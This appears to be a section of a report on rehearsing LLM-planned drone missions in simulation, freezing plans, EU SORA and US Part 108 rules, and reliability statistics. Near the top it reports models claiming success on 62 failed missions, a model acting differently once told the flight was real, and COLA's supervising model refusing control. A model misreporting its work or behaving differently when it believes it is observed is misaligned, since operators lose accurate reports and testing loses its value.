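| Long survey with a model supervising, ArduPilot | 3 of 9 passed |

The hospital mission shows another way a flight can differ from its simulation. The model queried an online map service for the nearest hospital, and neither the operator nor the model controls the result, so a plan tested one day could send the aircraft somewhere else the next. The operator should look up the mast's coordinates once, check them and put them in the plan.

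The models reported 62 of the 123 failures as successes, partly because of false messages from DroneServer. In 30 of the 62, they repeated a false success message from it. In 20 of the other 32, a model sent its next command without checking that the aircraft had arrived, then reported success. One model reported that the mission was complete and, in the same message, gave a position 1,209 m from the launch point.

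Ramos Silva and Burke repaired the server and flew the affected trials again, which removed some but not all of the failures. A live model's behaviour thus depends partly on the messages it receives from other software. Updating the server requires a new rehearsal even if the model and prompt stay the same.

A model's good result on one autopilot is weak evidence of how it will do on the other. When uploading a waypoint mission, five models succeeded in all five attempts on ArduPilot. Only three did on PX4, where another three failed every time. A server fault caused part of this gap, but part remained after the repair because PX4 handles waypoints and signals the end of a mission differently. Across the eight core missions, GPT-5.2 had one of the larger drops, from 97.4% on ArduPilot to 82.5% on PX4.

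The long survey gives some support for frozen plans. In one run, a script with no language model had DroneServer upload the survey to the autopilot. The researchers then shut down the program controlling the mission, leaving nothing connected to the server for about four minutes. The aircraft reached four more points in the plan during that time and later landed normally. When language models supervised a survey, six of nine trials ended early, and one of the three passes depended on a limit that the researchers had raised after earlier trials. Because each model flew only once and the comparison is with a script, the result can't show how much freezing alone would help.

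### Holding for ten seconds

The first mission was to climb to 20 m, hold there for about ten seconds and land. All 110 simulated flights passed, but the rules checked only the height and the landing. Ramos Silva and Burke measured the holds and found that only 26 were within 2 seconds of the target, while 53 were shorter than 8 seconds and 31 were longer than 12. The holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds.

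The models had no clock. A model could let time pass only by requesting something, such as the aircraft's position, and waiting for the reply. A hold therefore lasted roughly the number of requests times the time each one took. Typical holds ranged from 1.9 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 18.1 seconds for Claude Opus 5. In nine trials, a model wrote that it would wait ten seconds but sent the next command in the same message.

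None of the nine real flights held for within 2 seconds of its target time either. In four, the prompt only asked for a ten-second hold, and the holds lasted 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. In the other five, the prompt told the model to keep reading the aircraft's data until the time was up. All five holds ran too long, and the worst lasted 41.3 seconds instead of five.

The hardware also affected the timing. A position request took about 0.13 seconds on the ArduPilot aircraft and 1.13 seconds on the PX4 aircraft. The same model could check the position about once a second on the ArduPilot but only every 2.2 seconds on the PX4, so the same instruction produced a longer hold on the PX4. Testing in a simulator with a faster connection than the real drone would not reveal this longer hold.

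If the model makes the aircraft wait too briefly at the mast, the aircraft may take photographs while it is still moving, and too long a wait uses up the battery. A waypoint file specifies the wait as a hold time, which the autopilot measures with its own clock. The test oracle should check the hold time in the file against the log.

### DroneServer on real aircraft

Ramos Silva and Burke scored 27 real trials, and 25 passed. In the two failures, the model abandoned the task, once after the server rejected an impossible target and once after the aircraft's state had changed while the model was processing. The netted cage for the main flights was about 6 m across, and the server limited the aircraft to a height of 3 m and a speed of 2 m/s. A simulated mission at 20 m therefore does not test quite the same thing as these flights.

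The figure of 25 out of 27 also leaves out some attempts. In the main test, models from five providers had to roll an imaginary die, move 1 m in the direction it gave and land. All ten combinations of provider and aircraft eventually succeeded, but they needed 20 attempts in total. Another eight attempts from the day of the PX4 flights aren't in any of the study's counts.

The researchers treat the real flights as demonstrations, so they never combine them with simulated trials in a success rate. Simulated flights start from the same conditions, so five repeats can support an estimate with a margin of error, but conditions differ between real flights. Adding the 27 real flights to the 1,010 simulated ones would barely change the percentage, but readers might think the result described real flight.

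Ramos Silva and Burke also changed the model's standing instructions for the real flights. They replaced a statement that the aircraft was simulated with a paragraph stating that it was real, that the server limited every command and that a safety pilot could take over. Claude Haiku 4.5 then added a health check before take-off, which it had skipped in simulation.

The change was an improvement here, but a model that acts differently when its prompt indicates a real flight could also do something worse. One model's behaviour is weak evidence, and the extra check may have been chance or a response to the mention of a safety pilot. The operator can avoid this problem by giving the model the same text for the simulation and the flight, for example "Treat every command as one that a real aircraft may carry out."

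The operator also adapted the requests during the day. PX4 switches the motors off if the aircraft doesn't take off within ten seconds of arming, so the operator explained this limit in one version of the request. DeepSeek v4-pro, a slower model, succeeded only on its fifth attempt. It had no scored simulated trials because the broker had refused its requests six days earlier.

### COLA: four flights with three aircraft

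More unexpected things could happen in flights outside a cage. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, by Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, describes COLA, a system in which GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, coordinates three aircraft. One copy of the model supervises the mission and divides the waypoints, and a separate copy manages each aircraft. The team tested COLA extensively with simulated ArduPilot aircraft, then made four flights with three quad-planes, which are small aeroplanes with extra rotors for vertical take-off. Each quad-plane had its own safety pilot.

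In simulation, the aircraft took off by themselves. In the real flights, pilots launched them and handed control to COLA in the air, and this handover caused the most trouble.

| Flight | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Handover worked, but one aircraft missed its last waypoint in the wind and didn't start its return, so its pilot took over |
| 2 | The supervising model refused control and reported that safety conditions weren't met |
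| 3 | The same refusal, despite changes to the code |
| 4 | After changes to the prompt, the whole mission worked |

Ludwig and colleagues count flights 1 and 4 as successful, with one exception in flight 1. Their definition of success requires every aircraft to start its return without a pilot's help, so only flight 4 fully meets it. They suspected that a discrepancy in the reported altitude caused the refusals. They first tried to fix the problem in the code, which didn't help. Changing the prompt did, but the paper doesn't isolate which change was responsible. Because flight 4 used the new prompt, its success isn't evidence for the prompt used in the earlier tests.

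When the model refused control in flight, the operator kept resending the command, which hadn't happened in simulation. A rehearsal for the mast should include a refusal so that the operator knows what to do next.

Flight 4 also shows why some designers want a live model. The operator made an unplanned request for one aircraft to return early and another to take over its waypoints, and COLA carried it out. We can't tell from four flights with an old model how often this would work today. But the missed waypoint and the altitude discrepancy had little to do with how capable the model was, and the wind and sensors would be the same with a newer one.

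### Freezing the mast mission

The operator can identify a file by its hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents, commonly with SHA-256. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are identical.

1. **Save the plan that passed.** Hash the waypoint file or program, along with every script and software library that it needs.

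2. **Record the model and the prompt.** The set-up procedure already covers the request and the model's name and date. Add the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available commands, the exact model version, the provider and the settings. OpenAI also returns a "system_fingerprint" that helps users track changes on its side, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). For a frozen plan, these records help to explain a fault later. For a live model, they define what the operator tested.

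3. **Record the firmware build.** A version number may not be enough. Ramos Silva and Burke ran their scored ArduPilot trials on a development build of 4.7.0, which can differ from the release of the same number.

4. **Fingerprint the parameters.** When a ground station asks for the parameter list, PX4 first sends a hash of all names and values. This can show whether anything on the aircraft has changed since the operator last checked. It won't match the simulator's hash, because the real aircraft has its own sensor calibration. For ArduPilot, the operator can save the full list to a file and hash that. The list should come fresh from the aircraft, since a ground station's stored copy may have missed a change.

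5. **Fingerprint the site model.** Hash the terrain, mast, wires and no-fly areas together with their survey dates.

6. **Upload the plan and read it back.** Download the mission from the aircraft and compare it with the file item by item. An exact comparison can fail because ArduPilot rounds some values and stores the launch position as item 0. The operator should allow a few centimetres in position but no difference in the order or type of commands.

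7. **Check again just before take-off.** MAVLink defines separate identification numbers for the mission, the geofence and the emergency landing points. The autopilot assigns a new number at each upload, so the operator can write the numbers down in step 6 and compare them at the launch site. A zero means that there is no plan or that the autopilot doesn't support the check. The numbers may be random, so they can't show that the real aircraft has the same plan as the simulated one.

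8. **Block late changes.** ArduPilot accepts a new mission even while it's flying the old one. Only one ground station should be able to send missions, and the language model's program should have no connection to the aircraft if its work is done.

### Changes that need a new rehearsal

How much the operator must repeat depends on whether the plan is frozen.

| Change since the rehearsal | Frozen mast plan | Model commanding in flight |
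|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings or provider | Nothing | Repeat all runs |
| Prompt, command descriptions or server software | Nothing, if the server only uploads the file | Repeat all runs |
| New answer from the model, or any edited waypoint, speed or hold time | Repeat the whole rehearsal | Repeat all runs if the edit changes the model's instructions |
| Firmware, or parameters for flight and failsafes | Repeat the whole rehearsal | Repeat all runs |
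| Sensor calibration | Check the sensors on the ground | Check the sensors on the ground |
| Launch point | Recalculate heights and battery use, then fly the route again in simulation | Repeat the runs from the new point |
| Terrain, obstacles or no-fly areas | Repeat the whole rehearsal | Repeat all runs |
| Another battery of the same type | Measure its capacity and recalculate the reserve | Measure its capacity and recalculate the reserve |

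Repeating the whole rehearsal for one changed waypoint is practical because most of it is computer time. The 191 stress tests for the mast file take about 16 hours, so a plan edited in the evening can be ready the next day. There isn't time to rehearse an edit made at the launch site, so the operator should fly the old plan or go home.

### Comparing the real log with the simulated one

The first real flight, with a pilot watching, shows whether the simulation was realistic. Before comparing the simulation and flight logs, the operator should rerun the frozen plan in simulation with the wind, temperature and battery from the day of the flight. Otherwise, most of the differences will come from the change in weather.

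The comparison should start with the order of commands, flight modes, waypoints, photographs and landing. For a frozen plan without any failsafe, the order should be identical in simulation and in flight. With a live model, the operator should instead check whether the real flight falls within the range of the simulated ones. A 20-second hold is within range if the simulated holds lasted from 2 to 25 seconds, but it may still be unacceptable.

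The next step is to compare the numbers at each waypoint, such as time, position, height and battery use, using limits that the operator wrote down before the flight. Suppose the new simulation predicts 62 Wh and the aircraft uses 68 Wh. The warm battery holds 80 Wh, so the aircraft lands with 12 Wh instead of the predicted 18 Wh. It returns safely, but the mission fails the 16 Wh reserve requirement, and the power model needs correcting before the next flight.

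Logs can also disappear. The 4.7.0 update erases them on boards that store logs in built-in flash memory, so the operator should download them before updating. In the DroneServer study, one of the extra recording systems was faulty in at least 44% of the trials. The results were still usable because the scores relied on other records.

A flight log can match the simulation log and still be wrong about where the aircraft was. On the ArduPilot drone in the cage, nearby electronics had warmed the barometer by about 10 °C. At take-off, air from the propellers cooled it, and each degree of cooling registered as a climb of 0.5 to 0.9 m. The autopilot flew lower to correct for this false climb, while every height display stayed steady. If the mast drone's barometer cooled by 5 °C, the aircraft could be 2.5 to 4.5 m too low even though its log matched the simulation. The operator therefore needs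 at least one measurement independent of the autopilot's estimate. The inspection photographs can provide it, because the part of the mast at the centre of each picture shows how high the camera was.

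## What aviation regulators accept from simulation

If the simulated and real logs match, they can also help the operator get permission to fly. The pilot can't see a small drone at 2 km, so the mast mission is a flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Such flights need an authority's approval in both the EU and the United States. European authorities can accept simulation as part of the evidence if the operator shows that the simulator is realistic enough. The United States still has no final rule for routine BVLOS flights.

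### The European risk method

The EU sorts drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights are the least risky and need no approval, while "certified" ones need much the same oversight as crewed aircraft. The mast mission belongs to the "specific" category between them, so its operator must assess the risk and apply to the national aviation authority for approval.

The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS published version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted it in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) but kept the version 2.0 material in force, so applicants have to state which version they follow. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority introduced its own version, UK SORA, in April 2025.

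EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the full method. The method's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per ten million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps them apart.

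The operator starts by working out two risks. Ground risk depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density anywhere under the route and its safety margins. Air risk has four classes, from a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to d, where the risk of meeting one is highest. Together they determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. For a drone like the one in the mast mission, less than 1 m across and slower than 25 m/s, the results are:

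| People per km² | Typical area | Ground risk class | SAIL at air risk b | SAIL at air risk c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Forest, large farms | 2 | II | IV |
| Under 50 | Small farms | 3 | II | IV |
| Under 500 | Houses on large plots | 4 | III | IV |
| Under 5,000 | Suburbs | 5 | IV | IV |

If the mast stands among small farms and the air risk class is b, the mission is SAIL II. If the straight line to the mast crosses a few streets of houses, the whole mission can become SAIL III, because the SAIL depends on the most crowded part of the route. Flying around the houses may save the operator more work than any simulation would.

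### Failure rates behind the levels

Each SAIL corresponds to a maximum rate at which the operator may lose control of the flight.

| SAIL | Loss of control, at most | Evidence for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|
| I | Once in 10 flight hours | Designer's statement |
| II | Once in 100 | Designer's statement |
| III | Once in 1,000 | Designer's statement |
| IV | Once in 10,000 | EASA design verification report |
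| V | Once in 100,000 | EASA type certificate |
| VI | Once in 1,000,000 | EASA type certificate |

EASA gives the rates for SAIL IV to VI directly. The SAIL III rate follows from an example in which technical faults cause one loss of control in 10,000 hours and account for a tenth of all losses of control. The rates for SAIL I and II follow from the 30 and 300 hours of failure-free test flying that EASA links to those levels, respectively.

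Besides crashes, loss of control includes leaving the permitted volume of air, ending the flight in an unplanned emergency shutdown, and any situation whose outcome depends mostly on luck. At SAIL II, the limit is about one loss of control in 500 mast missions, since each mission takes 700 seconds in calm air. That rate would be too high for an airline, but it is tolerable for a 2 kg drone over farmland because there is rarely anybody beneath it.

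The operator doesn't have to measure this rate. SORA lists 17 safety objectives, such as trained crew and proper maintenance, and treats an operation that meets them at the required level as safe enough.

### How safe, and how well shown

Each objective has a required level of "robustness", which combines integrity (how much a measure reduces the risk) and assurance (how certain anyone can be that it does). The lower of the two sets the level of robustness. If the mast drone has an excellent emergency system but the operator offers only a signed declaration that it works, the system has high integrity but low assurance, so its robustness is low.

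EASA describes three general levels of assurance:

- **Low:** the applicant declares that the measure is good enough. The authority can still ask for evidence.
- **Medium:** the applicant also supplies evidence, unless the declaration follows a method that EASA has published.
- **High:** the authority, or a body it appoints, checks the claim itself.

Rehearsing a mission in simulation mainly helps with assurance. Running the same plan through another thousand simulations may give better grounds for believing the aircraft is safe, but it doesn't make the aircraft safer.

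### Where simulation counts

At SAIL II, the operator needn't show the authority anything for six of the 17 objectives, and ten require only low robustness. The remaining one, which covers operational procedures, requires medium robustness and is the objective for which EASA most clearly accepts simulation.

The operator must show that the procedures for abnormal situations and emergencies work. For the mast mission, these include the responses to a lost radio link, a low battery and a loss of satellite positioning. The operator can prove them with flight tests, another method the authority accepts, or simulation, if the simulation is "proven valid for the intended purpose with positive results".

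This condition applies to the procedures, not to the mission plan. If none of the 191 stress tests of the mast plan includes a lost link, passing them all is no evidence that the lost-link procedure works. The 30 positioning-fault runs are much closer to what the authority needs, because they test how the aircraft and crew respond when something fails.

Simulation can also reduce test flying. An operator who doesn't simulate the procedures has to flight-test all their relevant aspects, but one who does can simulate dangerous cases, such as losing satellite positioning beside a guy wire, and use real flights for cases that are safe to try over an open field.

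From SAIL III upwards, procedures need high robustness, so the authority or its appointed body has to validate the simulations as well as the procedures. Flight tests must also either cover everything the aircraft may do in service or be demonstrably harder than real operations.

The designer can also use simulation, for example at SAIL III to help show that the drone can handle the weather described in its manual. From SAIL IV, EASA verifies the design, and an operator's simulations can't replace that review.

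Simulated hours cannot replace flight hours. EASA lets operators support some objectives with a record of real flying, including 300 hours for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. The test programme must use enough individual aircraft and set safe lifetimes for parts that wear out. A simulated motor bearing doesn't wear out unless the simulator models wear, so 300 hours of SITL would miss much of what these flights are meant to find.

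### Making a simulation credible

A simulation must be valid for its purpose, but regulators set no numerical threshold for this, so the operator has to propose one and defend it. The purpose should be narrow, because an operator can't prove that a simulator is realistic in general. A few flights can test, for example, whether it predicts how far the drone travels past a boundary before it stops.

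Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone crossing the edge of its planned flight area at 10 m/s will stop 12 m beyond the edge. In five real tests over an open field, the drone stops after 13, 14, 14, 15 and 17 m. The simulator therefore underestimates the stopping distance by 2.6 m on average and by 5 m at worst.

If the simulator predicts 19 m in a strong tailwind that the operator hasn't flown in, adding the worst known error gives 24 m. EASA also expects the operator to consider navigation accuracy, map errors and delays when setting the boundaries. With the earlier allowances of 3 m for position and 2 m for the map, the margin becomes 29 m. This assumes the simulator's error doesn't grow with the wind, so at least one of the real tests should be on a windy day.

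NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, is a useful checklist for this work. It separates verification, which checks whether the program calculates correctly, from validation, which checks whether the results match reality. It also covers the quality of the input data and the uncertainty of the results. A simulator could correctly calculate a flight over flat ground and still be wrong about the mast, because the real site has a hill.

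The evidence also needs a clear record. For procedures at medium or high robustness, EASA lists what to include: the operator's name and registration number, the date and place, the equipment or simulator used, the purpose, the expected and actual results, the conclusions, and the signature of the person the operator appointed to run the tests. The operator should write down the expected results before the runs, as with the plan's pass conditions. The hashes of the plan, parameters and site model can go in the same record so the authority knows which versions the results apply to.

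### The mast mission as an application

| Claim | Can simulation support it? | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency procedures work | Yes | Real flights that show the simulator is realistic |
| The margin around the route is wide enough | Partly | Measured stopping distances, position errors and map errors |
| The flight ends if the drone leaves the permitted volume | Partly | A test of the actual shutdown system |
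| Few people are under the route | No | A population map that the authority accepts |
| The drone can avoid crewed aircraft | Partly | Airspace data, and a detection system or an observer |
| The radio link is good enough at the mast | Partly | The designer's figures and signal monitoring in flight |
| The crew and maintenance are adequate | No | Training and maintenance records |

The "partly" entries for crewed aircraft and the radio link are judgements. A simulator can test how the drone reacts to an approaching helicopter, but it can't show how often helicopters fly past the mast.

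An observer who watches the sky and warns the pilot is an accepted way of avoiding other aircraft. EASA assumes the observer can't spot traffic more than about 3.7 km away and wants warnings to reach the pilot within 15 seconds. One observer partway along the 2 km route might be enough, but the flight would no longer be unattended.

The table largely omits the mission's most obvious danger, hitting the mast or a guy wire, because SORA deals with deaths among people who aren't involved in the flight. Damage to critical infrastructure needs a separate assessment with the organisation responsible for it. An authority could reasonably approve a flight that poses almost no risk to people but a considerable risk to the antennas, so the operator should also show the clearance results to the mast's owner.

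### A new plan for every flight

In the EU, the national aviation authority approves an operation, meaning a type of flight with a particular aircraft, place and set of limits. Evidence for the aircraft's design is separate and ranges from a designer's statement to a type certificate. An individual mission plan normally needs no separate approval.

The operator can define a narrow corridor for each planned path or, according to EASA, a larger volume for many similar flights whose paths change. If the authority approved a volume around the route to the mast with a ceiling of 60 m above ground, a language model could write a different plan every week, and the operator would not need to apply again as long as each plan stayed inside the volume and met the other conditions. A plan that left the volume to avoid a crane would need an amendment to the approval, even if it had passed every simulation.

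An operator with good enough procedures for choosing flight areas can also apply for approval that isn't limited to one location. Such approval could suit a company that inspects hundreds of masts.

SORA's safety objectives make no special provision for plans that a language model writes. But the operator must define its flight-planning procedures, so the method for generating, checking and freezing a plan belongs in the operations manual. The authority would then judge that method, and the most useful evidence would be how reliably the method catches bad plans.

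A model that commands the drone in flight may count as an external service if another company runs it and the safety of the flight depends on it. EASA lists flight planning and management among its examples of such services. At SAIL II, the operator has to declare that the service performs well enough. At SAIL III, the operator needs evidence that it will do so for the whole flight, and a way to monitor it. That would be difficult with a model that the provider can change or withdraw without warning. A frozen waypoint file largely avoids the problem because the flight no longer depends on the model.

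The authority might also treat a live model as a novel or complex feature. Even at SAIL II, the designer would then have to explain in writing how the system works and why a likely failure wouldn't create a serious hazard. The easiest argument is probably that the model can't override a separate geofence and shutdown system.

EU law also uses "autonomous" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean a flight in which the pilot cannot intervene. If nobody is watching the mast drone but a pilot could still take over, the flight is not legally autonomous.

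### The United States and Part 108

American operators currently need a waiver, granted case by case, for most BVLOS flights. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing this system. According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), the proposal would add Part 108 to the federal aviation rules to govern the flights and Part 146 to govern companies that provide supporting services.

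The proposal is not yet law. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA had already missed an earlier deadline, which an executive order set for 2 April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

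Under the proposal, approval would again cover more than a single plan. According to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, the operator would have to get approval for the area, run checks before each flight, follow the manufacturer's instructions and normally stay below 400 feet. The mast mission, at 42 m (138 feet) above its launch point, would be well below that limit. DLA Piper notes that operators would also have to train their staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems from cyberattack. Larger and more complex operations would need a certificate and further safety procedures.

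Manufacturers would have to show that their aircraft meet standards that the FAA accepts. Simulation will probably matter most in showing this, and how much it counts will depend on the details of those standards. For an American operator, evidence prepared for SORA may not count in the same way.

The FAA proposed that, in some circumstances, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position should give way to drones. In January 2026, it asked for more comments on this part of the proposal and, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, on technology for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. Ryan reports that government auditors later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. The operator can already simulate a small plane approaching the mast, but can't write a final pass condition until the FAA decides which aircraft must give way.

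## Deciding whether a mission may fly unattended

An authority's approval sets limits on where and how the drone may fly. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular plan may fly with nobody watching. That decision rests on five premises:

1. The simulated flights passed.
2. The test oracle can tell a good flight from a bad one.
3. The scenarios cover what the aircraft will meet.
4. The simulator is accurate in those scenarios.
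5. The plan on the aircraft is the plan that passed.

If all five are true, the real flight should pass too. If one is false, the others can't make up for it.

Engineers call a written argument of this kind an assurance case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses one for a system that automatically decides whether a small drone may fly. The case's top claim is that the drone can safely complete its mission in the specified conditions. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument.

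| Premise | Evidence it needs | Possible defeater at the mast |
|---|---|---|
| The flights passed | Logs of every run, including the failures | The operator dismissed three failures as simulator glitches |
| The oracle is sound | Flights labelled by experts, and bad plans that it must reject | It measures the distance to the mast but not to the guy wires |
| The scenarios cover the real conditions | Incident reports, weather records and a site visit | A rigger has added an antenna arm |
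| The simulator is accurate there | Real flights compared with simulated ones in similar conditions | Gusts behind the hill are stronger than the simulated ones |
| The plan is the same | Matching hashes, and the mission read back from the aircraft | Somebody moved a waypoint at the launch site |

Coverage is usually the weakest premise because nobody can check a list of conditions against the ones it leaves out. Good records can show whether the flights passed and whether the plan is the same. Experts can check a sample of the oracle's verdicts, and test flights can check the simulator. *SCALOFT* (2025) addresses coverage by varying the situations in a digital copy of a mine. This can measure how many of the listed situations a drone has met, but the number missing from the list remains unknown.

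The Amazon crash near Detroit in November 2026 shows that a missing condition can be as ordinary as an overhead cable. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the drone had just made its delivery when it clipped a cable on the way up and lost a propeller. A witness on the ground had noticed that the drone was under a wire and would hit it. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that two US agencies are investigating.

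### What clean runs show

As in the stress tests, a plan with failure rate p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent runs. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the operator can be 95% confident that the plan fails in less than about 1% of the simulated conditions.

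Only runs with randomly drawn conditions count toward the 300 required. Of the 191 stress tests for the mast plan, 59 were random, so the operator needs 241 more, which take about 20 hours at 5 minutes each. If a run fails and the operator repairs the plan, the count starts again from zero.

The upper limit on the failure probability p is higher if the oracle misses some failures. If it passes a quarter of bad flights, each run reveals a failure with probability 0.75p, and the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.75n), or 4/n. For the 300 runs, that is 1.3%.

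The runs must also be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the problem of correlated tests for software in general. All 300 mast runs use the same site model, so if the model omits a guy wire, 300 runs are no more likely than one to reveal the error.

### Why more runs stop helping

Suppose 2% of real flights meet conditions that the simulator lacks, and half of those flights fail. The real failure rate is then

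0.98 × p + 0.02 × 0.5.

The second term is 1%, and no number of simulated runs can reduce it.

| Clean runs | Computer time | Limit on p | Limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | 1% | 1.98% |
| 3,000 | 10 days | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 30,000 | 104 days | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The last 27,000 runs take more than three months and lower the limit by less than 0.1 percentage points. The operator would do better to spend a day at the mast looking for missing wires.

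The 2% and the half are invented, and in practice nobody knows either number. A few attended flights aren't enough to estimate them. If 1% of flights fail, there is still a 61% chance that 50 flights will all succeed.

### How many flight hours a target needs

The same reasoning applies to flight hours. The target for the third of the six European risk levels is an average of one aircraft loss per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the chance of flying T hours without a loss is e^(−T/1,000), which falls to 5% at T ≈ 3,000 hours.

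The mast mission takes 700 seconds, so 3,000 hours is about 15,400 missions. One drone flying once a day would take 42 years to fly them. Fifty drones, each flying six missions a day, would take less than two months. A single loss along the way raises the requirement to about 4,700 hours.

The flight hours must also be relevant to the mission. Flights over flat farmland provide little evidence of how a drone will handle gusts beside a mast, and flights with old firmware may not count for the new version.

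Earlier evidence can reduce the number of hours required. For self-driving cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which such evidence cuts the distance that must be driven without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) includes failure-free operation in simulation as evidence that strengthens confidence before road tests begin.

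A simplified version for the mast drone shows what this depends on. Suppose that before any flights the operator has confidence c that the loss rate is no worse than one in 10,000 hours. If that is wrong, assume the rate is just above one in 1,000. The clean hours needed to become 95% confident of meeting the target are

T = ln(19 × (1 − c)/c) ÷ (1/1,000 − 1/10,000).

The answer is about 830 hours with c = 90% and about 3,300 with c = 50%, where the earlier evidence doesn't reduce the hours required. With c = 95% it is zero, because the operator has assumed the conclusion. Simulation can justify a high c only if the simulator includes whatever is likely to destroy the drone, so justifying c raises the coverage problem again.

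### Is simulation ever enough?

Relying on simulation is easiest to justify where a crash would destroy only the drone. If the drone costs $3,000 and 1% of flights end in a loss, the average loss is $30 a flight, which may be much less than the cost of sending a climber up the mast. Closing the area keeps people out from under the drone, and a geofence and automatic return limit the damage a bad plan can do. Narrow limits on wind and daylight also rule out many conditions that the simulator handles badly.

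Requiring flight evidence can make approval very slow. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022) followed several manufacturers through an FAA process that certifies low-risk drones by flight testing. The initial estimate was 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the main flight tests. The report attributes much of the delay to paperwork and changing requirements, however.

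The case for flight experience is that real flights include conditions nobody thought to simulate. Under the same process, the FAA published its criteria for one delivery drone, the Wingcopter 198, in the Federal Register (2022). The manufacturer must fly the drone in the worst combinations of wind, weight, temperature and other conditions, and show by test that losing GPS or the radio link doesn't make it leave its area or go out of control. Once an aircraft starts testing, every flight goes into the report. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures was acceptable, the FAA answered that no percentage was. Another asked whether a reliability analysis could replace some flight hours, and the FAA replied that the purpose of the testing was to accumulate successful hours in the air.

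The FAA adjusts the required hours to the risk, so a drone that works on farms needs fewer than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. But it doesn't reduce them to zero. A good reason to keep some is the take-off fault that Chambers and colleagues saw in one real flight in seven but never in simulation.

Flight hours and simulation mostly test different things. Motors, batteries, radios and firmware need hours in the air, and those hours still count when the plan changes. The plan changes often, and simulation is good at testing it. If a well-tested drone is flying a new waypoint file at a mast it has already visited, and nobody is underneath, simulation with failsafes and narrow limits can be enough to approve an unattended flight. Simulation is not enough for a new type of drone or a first visit to a mast.

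### What commercial operators rely on

Companies that fly drones remotely usually have somebody watching. Few of their flights would count as unattended in the sense used here.

The closest match to the mast mission is a utility's inspection of its equipment with drones kept in docking stations. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Public Service Electric & Gas, a New Jersey company, lets one remote pilot fly up to four drones along preplanned waypoints inside a geofence, by day and clear of cloud. Before operations, the pilot must survey the site for obstacles and confirm that the radio link is strong enough along the whole route. The automatic return must also stay inside the permitted area. After maintenance, including software upgrades, a drone needs a test flight under the ordinary rules, which require the pilot to keep it in sight.

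The mast plan would not meet the condition that the drone fly at 100 feet above the ground between sites, where no structure shields it from other aircraft. The plan starts at 42 m (138 feet) above the launch point, so the drone would have to follow the slope instead.

Skydio, which makes docked drones, also has a waiver, for up to 20 drones per pilot. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) requires each drone to have an independent system for ending the flight safely if the control system fails, and the pilot must check that system before every flight. The conditions mention a simulator only for training pilots. Neither waiver requires its holder to rehearse a route in simulation, though both also require the holder to follow the procedures in its application.

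Player and Stoltz, who both work for Skydio, explain in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* how the company persuaded the FAA that one pilot could manage several drones. The software flies the routes and handles low batteries and lost links. The pilot can pause, lower or recall the whole fleet with one click. DroneXL (2026) notes that Skydio didn't publish the conditions of the approvals it announced that March.

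Delivery companies use similar layers of protection:

| Company | Drones per remote pilot | Other people | Automatic protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS, 2023 | 1 at first | Ground crew | Geofence, parachute with its own battery |
| Wing, 2025 | Up to 100 | Observers who watch the airspace | Geofence, independent flight termination |
| Zipline, 2026 | Not stated | Staff in a remote centre | Return to dock, parachute |

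UPS moved its pilots to a centre in Kentucky to fly drones in other states. According to the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), the company reported more than 10,000 earlier flights and three phases of tests of the radar that would replace its observers. Crew members can't alter the stored routes, but they can tell the drone to hold, turn back, resume or make an emergency landing.

Under the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), Wing may fly in cloud and with no visibility at its test sites, but at operational sites it needs half a mile of visibility and must stay out of cloud. Wing can therefore gain experience of bad weather where a crash would do less harm.

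Zipline has the most flight experience of the three. Zipline's *Safety Facts* lists hundreds of thousands of flights at test sites and more than 500 automatic checks before each launch. In slides for the UN's aviation agency, Zipline reports more than 2.3 million commercial flights with no injuries. By the 3/n rule, that puts the injury rate below about 1.3 per million flights. This limit doesn't apply to crashes, because a drone can crash without hurting anybody.

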